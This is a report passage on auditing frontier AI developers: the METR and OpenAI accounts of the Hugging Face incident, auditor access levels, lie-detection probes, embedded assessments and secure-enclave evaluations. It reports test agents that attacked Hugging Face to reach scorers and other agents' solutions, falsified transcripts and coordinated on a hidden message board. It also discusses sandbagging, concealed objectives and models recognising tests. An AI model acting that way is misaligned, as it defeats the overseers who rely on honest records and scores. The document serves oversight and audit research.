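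OpenAI had evidence that METR lacked. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and METR could only cite their estimate of 30–40%. OpenAI looked at many attempts by different models and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none had solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks helped to drive the behaviour.

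OpenAI also disclosed that a monitoring alert on 27 June led its staff to find that the agents were using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. This happened within the dates set for METR's investigation, but none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's response. An auditor who negotiates only over dates could miss a restriction on which questions the investigation covers.

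OpenAI's account of the agents' aims is incomplete but has some support, so it conflicts with Forlini's less than it first appears to. Forlini reports that the agents were not attacking Hugging Face to find the answers, since they had already worked out how to produce them. But when METR's tool analysed 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, it recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 and in solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

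Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at a conference. METR described the instructions briefly and quoted many messages. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. METR's findings, however, astonished thezvi.

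The reports are hardest to reconcile on the falsified transcripts. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found altered output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains whether they are. OpenAI read several drafts of METR's report before publication, but METR saw OpenAI's report only when it came out, so its investigators had no chance to ask about the discrepancy.

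## Choosing between model access, data, staff and on-site work

A completeness test can show that an auditor has all the records a developer kept, but not what the developer failed to record. Auditors with direct access can gather their own evidence by questioning the model, examining its internal workings, talking to staff or testing safeguards while they run.

### What each kind of access adds

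The simplest kind of model access is permission to query the model through an API. In the hypothetical case, an auditor could translate harmful requests into Swahili and count the refusals without reading the developer's results. The auditor could also try the longer conversations that the developer left out of the file.

Queries are better at establishing what a model can do than what it can't. Before Claude Mythos 5 was deployed, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR would have needed more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It therefore also relied on its knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

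Output probabilities show how close a model came to answering differently. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, but the reply contains only the token it picked. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, although it had only a 55% chance of starting with a refusal. An auditor who sees only that reply would record a success. To estimate the 55% from replies alone, the auditor would have to send the request about 100 times, and the margin of error would still be ten percentage points.

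Activations are the numbers a model's layers calculate as it turns a request into an answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that tend to accompany false answers.

Training data and checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training, can reveal behaviour that the finished model no longer shows. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 2% of the time at first and over 20% later in training. They warn that a model can also learn to stop writing down its plans, or to describe them in innocent terms. An auditor with the checkpoints could observe such a change and search the training tasks for whatever rewarded it.

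Staff know things nobody has written down, such as which warnings their colleagues routinely ignore. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, explains why interviews are useful: "They tell you what you're missing."

Access to live systems lets auditors test safeguards as the company runs them. A copy made for outsiders may lack recent changes, and some faults arise only when systems interact. During three weeks of on-site testing at Anthropic, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in systems that the sabotage report had described, though none severely undermined the report's main claims.

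### Measuring the value of access, data and computing power

Developers are reluctant to give outsiders deep access, because even an API can help someone extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each extra level of access improves an audit, and whether more data or computing power can make up for less access.

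Their framework treats an audit as a prediction task for which the researchers know the right answers. They first choose a property to detect, such as lying, and a way to score the auditor's performance. A probe then predicts the property from whatever the auditor could see. The researchers train probes at every combination of access, data and computing power, score them on cases not used in training, and keep the best score from the designs they tried.

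They then draw lines through combinations with equal scores, like contours on a map. If a line joins a combination of a lot of data and little access to one of little data and a lot of access, an auditor could substitute one resource for the other. If the lines run parallel to a resource's axis, adding that resource doesn't raise the score.

Goyal and colleagues applied the framework to three tasks. Each level of access includes the ones before it, and hidden layers become available one by one, starting with the layer closest to the output.

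| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in what the model predicts on average? | Does the reported response belong to this input or to another one? | Is the model lying in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
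| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power (size of probe) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, its fairness gap is ten percentage points. Larger probes reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

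Further access to the model adds little here because the gap is a difference between two averages of its outputs, which the auditor can already see. The difficulty is getting enough outputs. If a model approves about half of each group, a simple comparison of two applicants from each group has a standard error of about 50 percentage points. With 50 applicants from each, the standard error falls to about 10 points.

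In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer replaces the model's response with its response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored probes by how often they would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Probes that received only predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the average by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. That last gain may occur because the layer nearest the input retains traces of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but increasing probe size beyond the minimum rarely helped.

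Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69. The simulated developer was also fairly easy to catch, because it passed on real activations from the wrong input. A developer that made up activations to fit the query might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers convincingly is harder than changing an answer.

**Lie detection.** The language models had judged whether statements were true, under instructions to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. With one hidden layer, the score was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

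The benefit of full access depended on the model. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give someone auditing Mistral too little access.

Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Probes with hidden layers tended to do slightly worse on unfamiliar lies when trained on more transcripts. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is missing when a model lies for another reason.

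### When one resource can replace another

An auditor can accept more queries instead of deeper access when the outputs already contain the answer, as they do for fairness. But more yes-or-no predictions don't help an auditor find out whether the developer has swapped the responses.

Lie detection falls in between. On average, having thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for lacking access to one hidden layer, though it could for Mistral. An auditor negotiating with a nervous developer might therefore ask for only the layer nearest the output, which provided nearly all the benefit for most of the models, and give up the other layers in return for more transcripts.

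These trade-offs come from small classifiers with five inputs and from lies in a benchmark, so they are a poor guide to the exact amounts a real audit would need. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would in typical use.

Goyal and colleagues list internal documentation, deployment logs, training data, model weights and audit length as further dimensions for their framework. They did not test any of these, so their results don't show how much access to a hidden layer is worth compared with a well-organised set of records. Someone could estimate this by giving simulated auditors no documents, a summary or the full records at each level of model access.

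### Games in which auditors look for a hidden objective

Probes need labelled examples of what they should detect, but auditors often don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them what it had been trained to do. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the team limited to an API did not, while access to the model's weights and training data led to success.

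Only one team was limited to the API, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so the result alone cannot show which of the two an auditor should ask for first.

Later games have produced a similar pattern. *AuditBench* reports an experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models and a single team of auditors, and warns that such a game cannot measure how often a method succeeds. The researchers tried several of the more promising white-box techniques only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

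*AuditBench* extends the approach to more hidden behaviours and varies how well the models resist questioning, because a model that readily reveals its hidden behaviour is too easy to catch. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent acts as the auditor and has 15 turns to find a bias that researchers planted in a model. It can use two of those turns for an interpretability tool, which analyses the model's internal workings. Black-box auditing, which relies on queries alone, succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor who finds such a bias this way may therefore have been lucky that the model mentioned it. If a developer offers only queries, it is worth asking for the model's full written reasoning too.

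In all these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The experiments give auditors good reason to ask for more than API access, but little indication of how much more they would find with it.

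### The case for working inside the company

An auditor with more model access still would not know whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models can also recognise tests, so a final version that behaves well for an outside tester may behave differently in ordinary use.

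Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments would let auditors examine internal systems and follow up unexpected findings quickly. An on-site auditor could compare a document with what staff do and notice what the document leaves out. If something went wrong later, investigators would already have contracts, working accounts and some knowledge of the systems.

On-site work reduces the security risks of remote access, but visitors may overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an auditor might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can leave for a competitor at any time.

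Developers also face legal risks. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an embedded auditor's notes might also become evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on procedures for such demands in advance, but accept that developers must bear much of the risk, since an audit that could never find anything embarrassing would be of little use.

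### Commitments and the first pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors and called on its competitors to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic began with the METR team described earlier. It has also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

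OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would be able to tell.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
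- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests of how well its models are aligned.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These arrangements give outsiders much more access than an API does, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the voluntary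 pilots, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that anyone arranging an embedded assessment has to settle. Their recommendations are more demanding than the terms of OpenAI's pilots.

| Question | Recommendation by Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Mainly alignment and monitoring, with a topic for each assessor |
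| How do they get information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with the company's own risk assessors, with reasons for any refusal | Selected material, with OpenAI deciding on Transluce's further requests |
| How long does it last? | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Transluce starts on an agreed date |
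| What are the terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves its staff |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo, and one from Transluce without results on internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

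### What the developer still chooses

Even an auditor with excellent access to a model can miss a problem if the developer chooses which version to supply. Suppose a developer saves 50 checkpoints during training, and a worrying behaviour is visible in ten consecutive ones in the middle before the model learns to hide it. If the developer supplies the last five, the auditor sees nothing wrong. Five chosen at random would include at least one of the ten 69% of the time, and taking every tenth checkpoint would always include one. OpenAI's agreement with METR leaves less room for this kind of selection because it covers the company's largest run, whereas wording such as "a suitable run" would make it easier to pick a convenient one.

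The tools an auditor gets can matter as much as the model version. OpenAI explains that the setup around a model affects how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. An auditor whose copy lacks the tools that staff use might conclude that the model can't do a task it does for staff every day.

A developer that sets the dates of an on-site visit can schedule it after a clean-up or before a risky experiment. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options, but they mainly recommend that auditors be on site continuously, so that the developer can't choose a convenient time for a visit.

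Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint a liaison to coordinate the assessment. This would save time, but the liaison would also decide whom the auditor met first and which systems to demonstrate. An auditor could accept the liaison's suggestions for half the interviews and choose the other interviewees from a staff list. The advice to look at some records before the developer's presentation also applies on site.

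According to NPR, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI points out that auditors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But that won't help if auditors don't know whom to ask for, and an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to come forward if their employer will hear about it first.

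OpenAI has also tried to set priorities for the field. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. The areas may be sensible, but an auditor who adopts them lets the developer decide which topics come first.

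Even if the auditor finds something unexpected, readers may not learn of it. Apollo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Transluce will similarly publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

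Direct access still makes steering harder, especially if auditors can run their own searches. An auditor who can search the company's messages for "monitor turned off" may find a problem that no guide would have mentioned. If they have to request those messages, they must first suspect that the messages exist, and the developer learns from the request what they suspect. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had to ask OpenAI for all their data. An auditor negotiating access might do better with a few systems they can search freely than with more systems they can see only on request.

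### Working beside the people under audit

Auditors who spend months in a company's offices may start to think like its staff, even if the developer hides no documents. They eat lunch with engineers who believe their safeguards are good, and they learn to describe problems in the company's terms. They may also hope to work there one day.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to withdraw under the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants, which would generally exclude someone who had lived with or dated a person they were auditing. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority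 METR has over it.

METR's record is some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026, including the staff survey on Opus 4.6. But it did so before its team moved into Anthropic's offices, so the criticisms aren't evidence of how the move will affect its judgement. The objection about authority is harder to answer while access remains voluntary.

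Anthropic accepts that independence matters and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for its computing. Goodfire looks less independent. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Cooling-off periods could discourage auditors from going easy on a developer they hope to work for, but only if they cover jobs at that developer. Charnock and colleagues mainly propose them to stop auditors from taking secrets to competitors. However, they also cite an American rule that, for one year, bars certain senior bank examiners from paid work for a bank they examined.

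Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. More independence would not solve those problems, and an auditor who has never met the staff may have little idea where to look.

Embedded teams therefore work best alongside outsiders who have less access and fewer ties to the company. The outsiders could repeat any test that needs only queries, and relying on queries may lose very little accuracy for a question like fairness. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If an embedded team reported that a released model refused harmful requests equally well in every language, anyone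 with an API account and help from a Swahili speaker could check that claim for Swahili.

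## Using secure enclaves to test a model directly

An outsider who repeats a developer's test through an API has to send the developer every question. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may do well because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

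The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the auditor can't check whether it has kept them. Running the test on the auditor's own computers would protect the questions, but the auditor would need a copy of the model's weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, may solve this problem. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer that hides code and data from the machine's operator. The developer loads the model's weights, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither sees the other's material. Engineers call the general technique confidential computing.

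### How a test runs inside an enclave

The method depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer can use the hash to identify a model without revealing its weights.

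A typical test has six steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the software that will run and the results it will release. They can exchange a mock model and some fake questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
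3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes with a secret key that only this chip holds. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. Both parties check that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hashes match the software they agreed on. They also check that the attestation includes a random number they have just sent, because an old attestation would not.
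5. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to encrypt the weights, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the questions. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
6. Both parties approve the run. The software puts the questions to the model, calculates the results and sends them to whoever the parties have agreed should receive them. The enclave then shuts down.

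The encryption hides the data from the machine's operator, but not from the software inside the enclave. A program with a hidden network connection could copy the questions out, and its hash would still be valid. Each party therefore needs to read the other's code or have someone trustworthy read it. They also need to be able to rebuild the software from its source and get the same hash. Otherwise, they will know only that some fixed program is running, not whether it is the one that was reviewed.

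Developers may not want to show auditors the code that runs their models. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the privacy software PySyft, lets either party hide parts of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of such a system at the University of Cambridge. They tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models. The researchers compressed the model's weights to about four bits each to fit it into the available memory.

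They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (requests to summarize news articles), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke harmful replies). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a GPU, both without an enclave.

| | Compressed, in the enclave | Compressed, ordinary processor | Uncompressed, GPU |
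|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to XSum's own summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave made little difference to the scores. It reduced speed by about 10% and more than doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU slowed the model far more. Producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

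Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that ratio matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. The prices in their results put the enclave at about 48 times the cost of the GPU.

They expected that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. NVIDIA, whose H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves, reports a performance loss below 5%. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reviews tests of such systems and identifies encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU as the main bottleneck. Models with 70 billion parameters need a GPU enclave because a CPU can't move their weights through memory fast enough.

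The prototype's design includes a signed record that one file is the compressed version of another, so an auditor who tests a compressed model can link it to the original. But the record doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and in this case the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU.

### OpenMined's pilots

Schnabl and colleagues used a public model and public questions, so their test put no secrets at risk. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that also used only public material. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

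The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the result. Participants found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The institute could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

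In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had gone further by using a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Two organisations tested it with their own secret prompts:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
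- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither organisation could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI decrypted and judged the replies to its own prompts.

Trask and colleagues report that the method worked but give no scores, so the pilot provides no public evidence about how safe the model is. Many of them work at Google, AVERI or OpenMined, but they are open about the weaknesses. Gemini depended on proprietary code that Google could not practically replace with open code, so AVERI accepted an arrangement in which it could not have all of that code inspected. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services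 signed and checked the attestation.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave. The pilot made an accidental leak much less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat. A later test could reduce this dependence by using an outside verifier. NCC Group's *Public Report* on a 2025 security review commissioned by Google describes a version of the same platform that works with Intel's verification service.

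OpenMined has also helped outsiders study data they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project with the video site Dailymotion. Researchers wrote code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before running it on the real data. The researchers found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. In another demonstration, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI let evaluators query a private set of AI training data. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for AI evaluations.

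### Interpreting a signed score

In the invented case, an auditor writes 1,000 new harmful requests and has them run in an enclave. The signed result contains a refusal rate of 97%, a model hash beginning 7f3a, a hash of the requests and scoring code beginning c41e, and the hashes of the enclave's software.

| Claim | Does the signed score prove it? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model with hash 7f3a produced this score on test c41e | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | Nothing |
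| Nobody changed the questions or the score | Yes, on the same condition | Nothing |
| Customers are using this model | No | An attestation from the system that serves them |
| The product built on the model refuses 97% of such requests | No | A test that includes its filters, tools and hidden instructions |
| The model is safe in Swahili | No | Results for each language |
| The test covers the most important risks | No | Experts to judge the choice of test |
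| Other versions of the model did as well | No | A list of every version and run |

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) describes the same limit for enclaves that run AI models to score research proposals: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." It shows only that an approved model processed the unaltered input and that nobody changed the output.

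Even the "yes" answers in the table depend on what the chip signed. Schnabl and colleagues say that their attestation ties the result to the model and the test, but their program outline lists only the model and test hashes as items to sign. An auditor should check that the signed statement includes the score.

The score also depends on the scoring code. In the enclave, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU when the program marked unreadable replies wrong, and 57.4% when it ignored them. A chip's signature would be valid for either score, so the auditor should publish the scoring rules even if the questions stay secret.

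A developer could also load a version of the model that it had trained to be unusually cautious. The audit result would be genuine, but customers would be using a different version. Outsiders could not check for this at any of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, but Schnabl and colleagues' design would let them. Customers would use the model through another enclave, which would not start unless the model's hash matched that of the audited model. Each reply would come with a signed record linking it to the model and its audit result.

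Some companies already serve models from enclaves for privacy reasons. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the AI company Cohere does this in its Model Vault product. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the product, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. Such a service could also publish the hash of the model it runs, which an auditor could compare with 7f3a.

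Matching weights would not be enough to show how the product behaves, because its behavior also depends on its filters, hidden instructions and tools. The developer could load the filters and instructions into the enclave and have them hashed too. Tools are harder to include, because an AI agent that browses the web needs the outside connections that an enclave is meant to block. The auditor could test the agent on a simulated web inside the enclave, but the agent might behave differently on the real one.

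### What the developer can still control

Testing a model in a secure enclave takes away some of the developer's control over which information the auditor sees, and less of its control over the order in which the auditor sees it. The developer still decides how detailed that information is, unless the auditor negotiates for detailed results.

| | What the developer loses | What the developer keeps |
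|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choosing the questions, swapping the model or dropping bad answers after the run | Choosing which model to load and which tests to approve |
| Ordering | Arranging the questions, or making sure the auditor sees the developer's own score first | Deciding where to put the result in a system card |
| Granularity | Nothing automatically | Refusing to approve code that releases detailed results |

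Schnabl and colleagues' software releases a single combined result. If the auditor in the invented case agreed to receive only that, the result would again be 97%, and the Swahili failures would be hidden more securely than before. The auditor could instead write code that reports a refusal rate for each of the five languages. These percentages would reveal almost nothing about the model's weights, so the developer would have little reason to object. AVERI had much more detail in the Google pilot because it received every reply.

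The auditor needs to settle these details before the run, because the enclave deletes everything else when it shuts down. An auditor who later thinks of checking a sixth language will need another test.

Trask and colleagues mention a developer that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. In an enclave, the developer and the auditor must both approve every run, so the auditor would know about all 27 versions, but the public would know only if the auditor published a list. Schnabl and colleagues' design sends each result to a public log. The auditor should also receive results no later than the developer, because a developer that gets them first could hide a bad one.

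Developers can't check secret questions for mistakes. If 30 of the 1,000 requests were actually harmless, a good model might answer all 30 and score 97% instead of 100%. The auditor could reveal 50 randomly chosen questions after the test and retire them. That would let the developer look for errors in those questions while the other 95% stayed secret.

### Fixed tests and open-ended exploration

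Enclaves suit tests that both sides can describe in advance, but an auditor exploring a model usually chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. If each experiment needed 28 minutes of joint approval, as in the 2024 pilot, approving 20 experiments would take more than nine hours. Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

If the auditor only wants to ask questions, the parties could approve one program that accepts any text. Unlike with an ordinary API, the auditor could then follow up a strange answer without the developer learning what had attracted attention. But the developer also couldn't see misuse. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still use prompts to extract information about the model, so a developer would probably want to limit the number of prompts.

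Looking inside the model is harder to arrange. Suppose an auditor wants the activations from one layer, which are 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. For 1,000 replies of 500 tokens, the file would be about 4 GB, roughly the size of the compressed Llama model's weights. A developer couldn't easily check that a file that large contained nothing important. The auditor could run a lie-detecting probe inside the enclave and take out only its scores, but then couldn't examine the activations to find out why the probe had flagged a reply.

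*Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source language model inside the enclave to carry out commands that both sides have agreed on. This could make an investigation more flexible, because an AI tool could read private material and report only its conclusions. But the auditor would have to trust those conclusions without seeing the evidence, and the analysis tools in the Hugging Face investigation made errors that people took some time to catch.

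Auditors can't do all of their work in an enclave. For example, the embedded assessors that Charnock and colleagues recommend would talk to staff and examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents. An enclave can analyse the company's logs without revealing them, but a valid hash doesn't show that a log is complete, so the auditor would still need a completeness test.

Model size is another limit. The Google pilot used one GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of machines. Their colleagues in the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal information about a model.

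### Trusting the hardware makers

Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the chip's key and supplies some low-level software that outsiders can't inspect. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the system, but in the Cambridge prototype Amazon was both the cloud provider and the manufacturer.

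Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protections of some enclaves, so it matters who has access to the machine. A data centre that neither side controls is safer for both than the developer's own premises. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes protecting AI hardware against well-resourced attackers as an open problem. Google's platform has had some outside testing. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports that the platform's basic protections worked as intended but that some security weaknesses needed attention.

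An auditor could repeat a test on chips from several manufacturers and check that the results agree. Someone would then have to compromise every system to fake the score. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, each extra system also has a copy of the model's weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any one system could expose both.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

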